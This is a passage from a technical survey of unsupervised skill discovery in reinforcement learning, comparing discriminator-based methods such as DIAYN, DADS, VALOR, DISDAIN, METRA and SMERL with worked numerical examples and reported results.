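The 18.3% improvement that Cui and colleagues report is relative to the best single discriminator; the absolute difference is 9.1 percentage points. To compute coverage, they ran every skill for 20 seconds, divided the range of each velocity and gravity component into 50 bins, and averaged the share of bins that the skills reached. This measure ignores joint angles, so the robot that stood in many poses got credit for them only through the tilt of its trunk. It also treats each component separately, so it doesn't show whether, for example, the robot ever turned while running fast. By any reasonable measure, though, a robot that mostly stands in place has not learned many ways of walking.

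### Transitions

A discriminator can also judge how the state changes. In *Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills* (DADS), the quantity to maximise is

$$I(S';Z \mid S) = H(S' \mid S) - H(S' \mid S,Z)$$

It is large when many next states are possible from the current one but the label makes the next state predictable. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, could have trained a classifier to guess the label from the pair of states. They instead trained a network $q_\phi(s' \mid s,z)$ that predicts the next state from the current state and the label. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) calls this the forward form of mutual information, and the classifier's guess the reverse form. The reward compares the prediction under the correct label with the average prediction under $L$ labels drawn at random:

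$$r = \log \frac{q_\phi(s' \mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q_\phi(s' \mid s,z_i)}$$

Suppose the network gives the observed next state a density of 2.0 under the correct label, and densities of 2.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 under four random labels. The average of those four is 0.575, so the reward is $\ln(2.0/0.575) \approx 1.25$. If the network made the same prediction under every label, the reward would be zero.

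The denominator approximates $p(s' \mid s)$, which nobody can compute. With the true $p(s' \mid s)$, the formula would give a lower bound, but an error in the estimate can make skills look more distinct than they are. The average also draws labels from the prior, even though some may be unlikely given the current state.

The same skills can get a high reward based on single states and none based on transitions. In the previous section's example, four skills each walk to a different corner of a grid and stand there. Once they have arrived, a state discriminator gives them the full reward of $\ln 4$ at every step. Under DADS, the true conditional information is then zero, because the next state is the same corner whatever the label. Skills must keep moving in different ways to get any reward. *Explore, Discover and Learn* notes that when the state includes the robot's position, the DADS setup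 favours gaits that travel in different directions.

Once trained, the predictor can also be used for planning without further training. Given a task reward, the program simulates sequences of skills, runs the first skill of the best sequence for a number of steps, and then plans again. A classifier couldn't be used this way because it identifies which skill produced a state but doesn't predict where a skill will lead.

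### Whole trajectories

DIAYN adds up a separate score for every state, so the total would be the same if the states came in a different order. Two skills that go round the same loop in opposite directions could be indistinguishable, unless the state includes velocity. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, wanted skills like "move in a circle" instead of skills like "go to X", and therefore trained a classifier on the complete episode. Their method, VALOR, maximises

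$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(z \mid \tau)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi \mid z)$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\pi \mid z)$ is the policy's action entropy summed over the episode and $\beta$ sets its weight. VIC and DIAYN are special cases of this objective. If the classifier looks only at the final state, the result is VIC with a fixed prior, and if $\log q_\phi(z \mid \tau)$ is a sum over single states, the result is DIAYN.

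VALOR samples 11 equally spaced observations from each episode, about 25 steps apart in a 250-step training episode, so that skills can't be told apart by fast jitter. Its classifier, a bidirectional recurrent network, receives only the differences between successive samples. Two skills that stand still in different poses both produce zeros, so no classifier could separate them. The static poses that filled the A1 robot's repertoire would therefore earn no reward here.

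The drawback is that the reward comes once per episode. Achiam and colleagues compared VALOR, VIC and DIAYN with 64 skills each on the half-cheetah, the ant and a swimming robot. DIAYN learned faster because its reward is denser. The three methods found similar ranges of speeds and directions, although DIAYN more often learned skills that move to a fixed state and stay there. They caution that the comparison isn't definitive, since judging the behaviours is partly subjective. They also trained all three methods with a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than the one DIAYN originally used, and their DIAYN skills moved about less than those in the original work.

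Changing the training schedule helped more consistently than the choice of input. All three methods struggled when they started with many labels, so Achiam and colleagues started with a few and raised the number from $K$ to about $1.5K+1$ whenever the classifier's probability for the correct label reached roughly 0.86. Training became faster and more stable on the robots, but the behaviours did not become noticeably more varied. In a maze task for the ant, a controller that used fixed VALOR skills did about as well as one that learned everything from scratch.

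### The dispute over actions

Eysenbach and colleagues don't show the discriminator the agent's actions, because an onlooker can't see how hard a robot arm is squeezing a cup that doesn't move. Achiam and colleagues add that an agent could signal its label directly through its actions and ignore its surroundings. For instance, the half-cheetah might add a tiny torque at one ankle whenever $z=3$.

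Osa, Tangkaratt and Sugiyama (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Solutions in Deep Reinforcement Learning by Maximizing State-Action-Based Mutual Information*, argue that a discriminator can need actions as well as states. They construct a small environment in which two optimal policies visit all the states equally often but choose different actions. A classifier that receives both states and actions, $q(z \mid s,a)$, can separate these policies, whereas one that receives only states, $q(z \mid s)$, cannot. A classifier that receives transitions could also separate them if the different actions lead to different next states. Osa and colleagues accept that states are enough for teaching a robot to walk in various directions.

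The disagreement comes down to one term. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(S,A;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(A;Z \mid S)$$

and $I(A;Z \mid S)$ is exactly what DIAYN subtracts. To see what this does, suppose that a robot hand holds a cup that never moves during training, that the state contains no reading of grip force, and that the hand can grip either gently or firmly at each step. For two equally likely skills the objectives come to:

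| Behaviour of the two skills | $I(S;Z)$ | DIAYN's full objective | $I(S,A;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always grip gently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One always grips gently, the other firmly | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Each grips gently or firmly at random | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

DIAYN gives two skills the same reward whether their fixed grips are the same or different, and a higher reward if they vary their grip at random. A state-action discriminator gives more reward to two skills with different fixed grips than to two with the same grip.

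If somebody later fills the cup with water, the gentle grip may fail and the firm one may hold. The state-action method would then have preserved a useful difference that had no visible effect in training. If the two grips were instead two torques on a finger jammed against its stop, the numbers in the table would be the same, but the difference would be useless whether the cup was full or empty. A discriminator cannot tell a useful difference from a useless one if neither has any effect during training.

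Actions also reveal little about how a controller would react to events that never happened in training. Suppose one hand tightens when the cup slips and the other doesn't. If the cup never slips in training, both hands take the same actions in every state they visit, so even the state-action discriminator can't tell them apart. If the cup sometimes slips, their actions differ, but so do the states soon afterwards, because one cup stays put and the other falls. The case for including actions is therefore stronger for controllers that already act differently in ordinary conditions than for those that differ only in how they would handle a surprise.

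Osa and colleagues also changed how the classifier trains the policy. They wanted to avoid an intrinsic reward, which the agent has to process through a learned estimate of future returns, because errors in this estimate bias training. Their policy is deterministic, with action $\mu_\theta(s,z)$, and alongside the task return they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W \log q_\phi(z \mid s, \mu_\theta(s,z))\big]$$

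by computing its gradient through the classifier and back into the policy. The weight $W$ gives more influence to state-action pairs with a high estimated return. One consequence of this formula is that the gradient adjusts the action only in states that are already in memory. It gives the policy no credit for heading towards states where later behaviour would be easier to recognise. Osa and colleagues also avoided soft actor-critic, since its entropy bonus makes each skill's actions more random, which conflicts with making the label recognisable from the action.

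*Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses a filter $f$ to adjust how much state information the objective includes. It maximises $I(A;Z \mid f(S),f(S'))$, which is high if different policies take different actions between the same pair of filtered states. If $f$ keeps the complete state, the pair usually determines the action, which leaves nothing to diversify. (The motionless cup would be an exception, since either grip fits the same pair.) If $f$ discards everything, the policies must act differently all the time. A designer would choose a filter between these extremes.

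### Telling an agent from other policies

A classifier can also compare the agent with other policies, including its own past versions. Flet-Berliac, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic*, add a network called the adversary, which learns to predict the action probabilities of the policy, or actor. The actor receives a bonus for actions that the adversary considered unlikely:

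$$c\,\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{adv}}(a \mid s)\big]$$

If the actor chose an action with probability 0.5 and the adversary had assigned it probability 0.1, the bracket equals $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. The factor $c$ shrinks during training. The adversary learns more slowly than the actor, so it resembles an older version of the actor. In a simplified analysis, Flet-Berliac and colleagues show that the bonus keeps the new policy close to the current one but pushes it away from a mixture of earlier ones. Unlike DIAYN's game, this one is competitive, because the actor is rewarded for being hard to predict while the adversary is trained to predict it.

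The bonus helped with exploration. In a 3D maze of nine rooms where the goal was at least 270 steps away, the agent had an average return of 0.96 after four million steps. Two rival exploration methods were still at zero then and needed about six million steps to catch up, and three others had found nothing after ten million. But the diversity is spread over the course of training, which ends with a single policy, so there is no set of solutions to try when conditions change.

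Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, use several policies at once, though again to train one. Their method runs a leader and five followers in 24,576 parallel simulations, and the leader learns from its own data and the followers'. A discriminator $D$ predicts the policy's index $y$ from a state and an action. The followers receive $\lambda \log D(y \mid s,a)$ on top of the task reward, while the leader receives only the task reward. The bonus is cooperative in the same way as DIAYN's, because followers and discriminator both gain when the classification succeeds, although the paper calls it adversarial.

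Shitanda and colleagues found that followers can differ too much from the leader. To use a follower's data, the leader weights each sample by how likely it is to take the same action, relative to the follower. When their policies differ greatly, a few samples get huge weights and most count for almost nothing. For example, four samples with weights of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 are worth about as much as 1.2 equally weighted ones. Weights far from 1 also increase the bias from clipping, which limits each update.

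The remedy is a constraint that keeps the followers' action probabilities close to the leader's. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, an earlier method without the constraint had an effective sample size of 2.2% of the data. With the constraint, this rose to between 76% and 94%, depending on the constraint's strength. The final score improved much less, from 12,882 to 13,762. On a harder task for two robot arms, the score rose from 5.1 to 35.3. Two other tasks showed no significant gain, and in one of them the unconstrained followers had not drifted far from the leader. On simple walking tasks, a method with looser diversity learned faster. These results concern the speed and stability of training a single leader, so they don't show that a diverse set of finished policies would do worse in changed conditions.

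The discriminator contributed little. When Shitanda and colleagues removed its reward on two hand tasks, performance hardly changed, whereas removing the constraint made performance worse. With or without the reward, the discriminator's loss settled near $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, the value for random guessing among six policies. A larger $\lambda$ made the policies easy to tell apart in preliminary runs, but the researchers tuned $\lambda$ for performance and set it to zero on eight of their ten tasks.

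## When behaviours are distinguishable but hardly different

In Shitanda and colleagues' runs, the discriminator could hardly tell the policies apart. A perfect discriminator score can be just as unhelpful, because it doesn't measure how much the skills differ. With the A1 robot, for example, the discriminator identified the right skill every time, although the robot was only standing still in a hundred poses.

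### A reward that ignores distance

Suppose two half-cheetah skills are deterministic, and one always stops 1 cm further along the track than the other. A discriminator that receives the exact position identifies both skills without error, so each earns the full reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. They would earn the same reward if they stopped 10 metres apart.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace this to the definition of mutual information, which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions:

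$$I(S;Z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s,z)\,\|\,p(s)\,p(z)\big)$$

The divergence compares how much probability the distributions put on each state. It does not depend on the distance between states, so stretching the whole track a thousandfold would leave it unchanged. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* that minor differences can fully maximise the objective, as long as the discriminator can detect them.

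Noise makes distance matter, but only up to a point. Say each skill aims for a target and stops anywhere within 5 cm of it, with equal probability. Where the two ranges overlap, the discriminator can only guess, and elsewhere it is certain:

| Distance between targets | Overlap of the two ranges | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 cm | 50% | 0.347 |
| 10 cm | none | 0.693 |
| 10 m | none | 0.693 |

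The reward rises until the ranges of states visited by different skills no longer overlap, then levels off. DIAYN's bonus for random actions widens these ranges, so it pushes the skills' targets further apart, but only enough to keep the ranges separate despite the extra noise.

Adding more skills would raise the maximum reward and also crowd the state space. In a small two-dimensional box, this crowding can spread the skills over the whole area. Lintunen (2025) writes in *VendiRL* that with too few skills, they may only make small movements inside regions where the discriminator already recognises them, and that the volume of the state space grows so quickly with the number of dimensions that separate regions become trivial to find. A robot with many joints can therefore learn a great many distinguishable skills that barely move it.

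A common way of reporting progress has the same blind spot. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* converts the average reward, measured in bits, into an effective number of skills:

$$n_{\text{skills}} = 2^{\,\mathbb{E}[r]}$$

An average of 3 bits corresponds to eight distinguishable skills, whether they are eight gaits or eight slightly different ways of standing still.

### Why the agent stays in familiar states

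Even when the reward could still rise, the agent may have little incentive to look for the states that would raise it. Gregor and colleagues encountered this exploration problem with VIC. With four skills, the agent receives a reward of 1.38 in a familiar corner where the discriminator assigns 99% probability to the correct skill, but zero in a new room where the discriminator assigns equal probability to all four.

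When the discriminator is uncertain which skill led to a state, the reward falls and the agent learns to avoid that state. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* calls this pessimistic exploration and distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because several skills visit the same state, and only a change in their behaviour can reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the discriminator has seen too few examples, and further visits would reduce it. The reward falls by the same amount in both cases, although only aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to avoid the state.

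*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the skills become different by following the discriminator's output, but the discriminator cannot learn to separate them until they differ. Chance differences between untrained skills usually start the process, but Lintunen warns that a powerful discriminator can overfit to them by drawing a jagged boundary, and the policy may then settle on a poor solution. One remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between nearby inputs. This makes the skills harder to classify but encourages broader differences. Lintunen notes that researchers have hardly studied how strong the limit should be.

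### Rewarding disagreement

To counter the pessimism, *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* introduces a bonus called DISDAIN. The program trains $M$ discriminators from different random starting points and pays the agent for visiting states where they disagree:

$$r_{\text{DISDAIN}}(s) = H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_{\phi_i}(Z \mid s)\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\big[q_{\phi_i}(Z \mid s)\big]$$

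The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. Two discriminators and two skills are enough to show how the bonus works:

| State | Probability each discriminator gives skill 1 | First term | Second term | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, visited by skill 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Familiar, shared by both skills | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
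| New | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

In the shared state, both discriminators make the same uncertain prediction, so the agent gets no bonus for going there. In the new state, their predictions differ because they have generalised differently, so the agent gets a bonus. After enough visits, their predictions match and the bonus disappears. The agent receives the ordinary discriminator reward plus $\lambda$ times this bonus.

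The first test used a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. Episodes lasted 20 steps, long enough to reach all but one cell, so an agent with 128 labels could have learned up to 103 skills that ended in different places. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many, with around 90 in the best runs. A simpler bonus for rarely visited cells did about as well. Training several discriminators without rewarding agents when the discriminators disagreed helped only a little, so the improvement came mainly from the bonus. Agents with more skills also reached more of the cells later set as goals. These results cover the best ten of twenty runs for each method, and both bonuses made learning slower and more variable.

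The cell-counting bonus doesn't work in video games because the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. On 57 Atari games, DISDAIN increased the effective number of skills, while random network distillation, a popular novelty bonus, did not help noticeably at any weight. This may be because random network distillation was designed for fixed task rewards, whereas the discriminator reward changes as the discriminator learns.

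### State coverage in mazes

The effective number of skills counts separable skills, so it doesn't measure how much of the state space they cover. Poor coverage was already a familiar complaint when METRA was published. In that paper, Park and colleagues cite *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) for the observation that mutual-information methods often end up with simple, static behaviours.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, measured coverage directly. They divided each maze into a 10 by 10 grid and counted the squares that the learned skills reached, averaging over ten runs. The agent is a point that moves in two dimensions in the first three mazes below, and the four-legged ant in the other three.

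| Method | Point, empty | Point, S maze | Point, bottleneck | Ant, empty | Ant, U maze | Ant, Π maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 100 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 72.7 | 46.8 | 22.5 |
| DISDAIN | 100 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 45.8 | 22.9 |
| SMM | 100 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 99.5 | 58.9 | 25.4 |
| APS | 97.9 | 80.2 | 61.9 | 83.1 | 59.6 | 26.3 |
| DISCO-DANCE | 100 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 68.3 | 39.0 |

SMM adds a bonus for states to which a learned density model assigns low density. APS rewards states far from their nearest neighbours in a learned encoding. DISCO-DANCE is Kim and colleagues' own method.

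DIAYN covered the entire empty maze, so the discriminator reward doesn't always produce narrow skills. Its coverage fell to about half when walls made distant squares hard to reach. For the ant, the discriminator received only the body's position, so the skills could not earn reward by holding different poses. The low scores are therefore probably due more to the difficulty of exploring than to the fact that the reward doesn't depend on distance. DISDAIN helped in the point mazes with walls, but with the ant it did no better than plain DIAYN.

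Kim and colleagues suggest that DISDAIN's bonus for a state runs out as skills visit it. If one skill reaches a new room first and visits it often, the discriminators soon agree there, and a skill still stuck elsewhere would get no bonus for going to that room. SMM and APS do push skills out of familiar states, but don't direct them anywhere in particular.

DISCO-DANCE supplies a direction by picking one skill as a guide. From the end point of each skill, the program takes a series of random steps. It finds the most isolated state that these walks reach, and the skill that led there becomes the guide $z^*$. Skills that the discriminator recognises poorly then receive an additional term:

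$$r_{\text{guide}} = -\alpha\,\big(1 - q_\phi(z \mid s)\big)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a \mid s,z)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s,z^*)\big)$$

The term penalises a skill for acting differently from the guide, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. It applies only while $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ is at or below a threshold, and it weakens as the skill becomes recognisable. So skills follow the guide to the edge of the explored region, and the ordinary discriminator reward spreads them out from there.

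DISCO-DANCE had the highest coverage in all but one of the mazes in the table. Its inventors ran the rival methods themselves, and its score in the bottleneck maze varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 17. DISCO-DANCE still reached only 39 squares in the hardest ant maze.

### Contrastive estimation

Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, pays for exploration more directly. Zhao and colleagues explain it with mutual information in the form $H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$, where $T$ is a pair of successive states. CIC estimates $H(T)$ from the distance between each pair and its $k$ nearest neighbours in a batch of past experience. If those distances are $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in a learned encoding, the reward is

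$$r = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j\right)$$

An average distance of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.095, and an average distance of 10 gives 2.40. The reward keeps rising as the agent spreads out, and the agent can get it for reaching a new state without waiting for a discriminator to learn about that state.

A contrastive loss links the encoding to the skills. Each transition $i$ comes with the label $z_i$ that was active when it occurred. A network scores how well the label matches its own transition and every other transition in the batch, and training minimises

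$$-\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(c_{ij})}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the score for label $i$ and transition $j$. The loss is small when each label matches its own transition much better than the others. In Zhao and colleagues' account, it trains only the encoding and is not part of the reward, so the policy is paid directly only for exploring.

Zhao and colleagues report that CIC clearly outperformed earlier skill-based methods on the Unsupervised RL Benchmark, which Laskin and colleagues released in 2021. In this benchmark, agents practise without a task reward and are then fine-tuned on tasks. But the earlier skill-based methods were weak baselines, since Park and colleagues wrote in 2023 that pure exploration methods, which don't learn skills, still led on such benchmarks.

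Rewarding entropy can also reward a robot for doing nothing, because if wind blows it about, the states it visits still have high entropy. Zhao and colleagues built a variant of CIC in which one group of skills earns reward for high entropy and another for low entropy, so that some skills learn to keep things steady. It outperformed methods that only seek high entropy, even though it always switched from one group to the other halfway through each training episode.

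### Rewarding distance

In METRA, Park and colleagues maximise a Wasserstein distance instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another, so it requires a measure of distance between states. They use temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. Unlike a distance between raw sensor readings, temporal distance also makes sense when the agent sees only camera images.

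After several simplifications, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^{\!\top} z\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(s) - \phi(s')\| \le 1$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$ that are one step apart. The network $\phi$ maps each state to a point in a learned space, and the label $z$ is a direction in that space. At every step, the agent's reward is the distance it moves along $z$. Without the constraint, $\phi$ could inflate all distances and the reward would mean nothing. With it, two states can lie 40 units apart only if the agent needs at least 40 steps to get from one to the other.

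The two half-cheetah skills can now earn more together by ending farther apart. Suppose the learned space has one dimension, one skill has $z = +1$ and the other has $z = -1$, and both start from the same state. When their rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel, so together the skills earn $\phi(s_A) - \phi(s_B)$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their respective end points. If the end points are one step apart, the total is at most 1. If they are 10 metres apart and the robot covers 0.25 metres per step, the total can be as high as 40.

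The program runs the policy under random directions and adjusts $\phi$ to increase the objective while penalising steps longer than 1, with a penalty weight that adapts during training. Soft actor-critic trains the policy on the reward. Because the learned space has few dimensions, it tends to capture whatever takes longest to traverse. For the ant this is travel across the plane, so the ant learns to run in all directions without trying every leg position. Park and colleagues say that METRA was the first method of its kind to discover varied ways for a simulated quadruped and humanoid to move from camera images alone.

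### The reply from mutual information

Is mutual information to blame, then? Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that it can explain most of METRA's success. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.)

Their argument starts with METRA's constraint. In theory, every pair of neighbouring states must lie within distance 1. In practice, METRA uses a single penalty weight for all pairs, so it only keeps the average squared distance at or below 1, and some steps can be longer as long as others are shorter. The algorithm people run therefore differs slightly from the one in the Wasserstein derivation.

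Next they compare the training of $\phi$ with a contrastive lower bound on mutual information. With $v = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$ for the movement in the learned space, the bound is

$$I(S,S';Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top} z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{v^{\top} z'}\big]\Big]$$

where $z'$ is a random label. The first term is METRA's own objective. The second is a penalty for movements that would fit randomly chosen labels too, and for small movements it is approximately $\|v\|^2/2d$ when the labels are random directions in $d$ dimensions. This has the same form as METRA's penalty on squared distance. For $d = 2$ and a movement of length 1, the exact penalty is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. At length 3 the two are 1.59 and 2.25, so the match is good only if movements stay close to the average that METRA enforces.

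The policy's reward in METRA is only $v^{\top} z$. It leaves out the second term, which grows with the length of the movement and would discourage the agent from moving far. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe METRA's policy objective as mutual information plus an exploration term.

Zheng and colleagues tested this reading by building a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains $\phi$ directly on the contrastive bound, so it needs no adaptive penalty. It keeps the exploration term and trains the policy by predicting the total future movement in the learned space. On six control tasks, CSF performed about as well as METRA, both in exploring and in later tasks. When they removed parts of the method, the exploration term and the inner product between movement and label both proved important.

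The experiment supports Zheng and colleagues' claim that skill discovery can do without the Wasserstein distance. It does not show that the plain discriminator reward is enough, because CSF relies on an addition that DIAYN lacks. They also accept that maximising the information between states and skills may not prioritise coverage. The dispute is more about why METRA works than whether distinguishability is enough.

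A later comparison was less favourable to CSF. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), a different team from METRA's, trained a controller to reach random goals using each method's skills. On a simulated quadruped, the controller succeeded in 81% of trials with METRA's skills and 50% with CSF's. On a humanoid, the figures were 52% and 35%, but CSF's results varied so much across the four runs that this gap may be due to chance.

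### Which differences should count

The 2026 team behind GenDa, which builds on METRA, acknowledges that METRA's reward for temporal distance favours large movements over the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

Rho and colleagues found that METRA can fail to reward repetitive movement. A walking robot returns to nearly the same posture after each stride. If the state describes only the body, as it did for their humanoid, the stride starts and ends in nearly the same state, so the METRA reward for the whole stride, $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$, is close to zero. Adding the robot's position on the ground to the state would restore the reward, but position would then dominate the learned space, and how the body moves would have little influence on what the policy learns.

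Their humanoid has 69 controllable joint movements, and neither METRA nor DIAYN learned anything on it that looked like a human action. The researchers measured the distance between the learned motions and recordings of running. It was 132 for DIAYN and 140 for METRA, compared with 11 for an earlier method that learns from human recordings. Rho and colleagues returned to mutual information but fixed the encoding in advance, using contrastive training on 20 recorded motions. The recordings provided information that the discriminator reward could not, about which differences between behaviours were worth learning. From a single recording of a sidestep to the right, the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts.

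Lintunen proposes to make that judgement explicit. His method starts from a similarity function $k$, chosen by the user, which equals 1 for identical skills. The similarities between all $n$ skills form a matrix $K$, and the diversity of the set is its Vendi Score:

$$VS = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The score is 1 if all the skills are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. For two skills with similarity 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the score is 1.22, so they count as little more than one skill.

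One of Lintunen's functions is $k = e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the average positions of two skills. The resulting score depends on the unit of $d$, so choosing a unit means deciding which differences matter. With $d$ in metres, two half-cheetah skills that are on average 10 metres apart score 2.00, while two that are 1 cm apart score only 1.03, which seems sensible. With $d$ in centimetres, the skills 1 cm apart would score 1.87.

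VendiRL uses the Vendi Score as the agent's reward. Lintunen trained eight skills in a two-dimensional box with each of three similarity functions. The first compared the skills' directions from the centre, which produced skills that moved out at different angles. The second compared their average positions, which spread them apart. The third compared how widely each skill ranged, which produced a mixture of narrow and wide ones. Each set is diverse by its own measure but might score poorly on the other two. Lintunen hasn't tested whether any of the sets helps with later tasks, and the box is far simpler than a robot.

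The same score can also evaluate skills trained in other ways. When Lintunen measured similarity by how much the regions visited by the skills overlap, eight random skills scored 2.6 and eight skills trained with mutual information scored 7.6, close to the maximum of eight. However, the discriminator reward should do well when similarity is measured by overlap, and once the regions are separate, moving them further apart does not change the score.

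### Why near-identical skills offer no fallback

Suppose a half-cheetah has 50 forward-running skills that differ only by a few millimetres in trunk height. A precise discriminator can tell them all apart, but all 50 will probably hit a high hurdle placed on the track. In Kumar and colleagues' protocol, the robot would use 50 episodes to try them all and then get the same return as it would have from any one of them. If no two skills in a set differ in return by more than $\delta$ in any test environment, the set's worst-case score can exceed any single skill's by at most $\delta$.

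Skills that look alike in training may still behave differently after the environment changes. For example, a few millimetres of clearance could decide whether a robot passes under a low bar. But the discriminator's score does not reflect which small differences will matter later, so learning a useful one would be a matter of luck.

Wide coverage does not guarantee a fallback either. The GenDa team trained skills that always started from the same spot, then had the controller reach random goals from random starting positions. METRA's success rate fell from 52% to 4% on the humanoid and from 81% to 4% on the quadruped. CSF's fell to 8% and 1% respectively. The policies had learned to use the robot's absolute position, so the same skill label produced different paths from different starting points. Because all the skills share one network, one change in conditions can disrupt them all.

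GenDa gives the policy an encoding that keeps the information $\phi$ leaves out, which is mostly about the body. With random starts, its success rates were 68% on the humanoid and 35% on the quadruped.

Even skills that work from any starting point may not vary in the way needed to cope with a particular failure. If an ant can walk in 50 directions but uses the same gait for all of them, and that gait depends on a motor that fails, the ant may have no other way to walk in any of those directions.

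## Combining diversity with a task reward

Skills learned from the discriminator reward alone often fail at a given task. None of Eysenbach and colleagues' ant skills ran straight ahead, and when Kumar and colleagues trained DIAYN as a comparison on their own tasks, it solved them only occasionally. Skills that can't do the task under normal conditions are poor fallbacks when conditions change, so researchers working on robustness look for skills that differ from one another but all do the task well, and reward the agent for both. The difficulty is deciding how to weight the two rewards.

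Suppose the best half-cheetah policy gets a total reward of 5,000 over a 1,000-step episode, and the designer will accept a total up to 10% lower. The near-optimality constraint then requires every skill to get at least 4,500. One skill currently gets 4,400 and another gets 4,600. The methods below treat these two skills quite differently.

### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest method adds the two rewards at every step:

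$$r_{\text{total}} = r + w\, r_d$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $r_d$ is the diversity reward and $w$ is a fixed weight. With five equally likely skills, the discriminator reward is at most $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ per step. Kumar and colleagues tested this method with $w = 0.5$. On the half-cheetah, perfect recognition would then add about 805 points per episode, so a skill could let its task reward fall from 5,000 to about 4,200 to become recognisable and still increase its total reward. With $w = 10$, recognition would add about 16,100 points, and the robot could increase its total reward even if it stopped running altogether to become recognisable.

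The formula contains no threshold, so the rate of exchange between return and diversity is the same for a skill with a return of 4,400 as for one with a return of 4,600. This rate also depends on the scale of the task reward. If the designer doubles the reward for speed, diversity counts for half as much relative to speed.

Trying more weights may not help. Imagine that a skill can behave in one of three ways, with diversity measured on some numerical scale:

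| Behaviour | Return | Diversity | Sum at $w=90$ | Sum at $w=100$ | Sum at $w=110$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Unusual gait | 4,500 | 4 | 4,860 | 4,900 | 4,940 |
| Lying down, waving its legs | 0 | 50 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

The designer wants the unusual gait, but no weight on diversity makes it the best choice. The ordinary run scores highest at weights below 100, and lying down scores highest at weights above 100. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* that maximising a fixed weighted sum does not, in general, maximise diversity while keeping a required return.

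### SMERL: a bonus for good skills only

Kumar and colleagues state the constraint explicitly. Their method, Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning (SMERL), aims to solve

$$\max_\theta\; I(\tau; Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } z$$

where $R(\pi_z)$ is the return of skill $z$, $R^*$ is the best achievable return and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss. They derive this objective from a guarantee of robustness that holds for a restricted class of changes. Mutual information with whole trajectories is hard to compute, so they replace it with a sum over single states, which leads back to the DIAYN reward. The agent receives

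$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + w\,\mathbb{1}\big[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The program first trains an ordinary soft actor-critic agent on the task and uses its return as an estimate of $R^*$. Training then follows DIAYN's loop, except that the program computes the agent's reward only after each episode. It adds up the task rewards, and if the total is high enough, it adds the weighted discriminator reward to every step of the episode. Otherwise the steps keep only their task reward.

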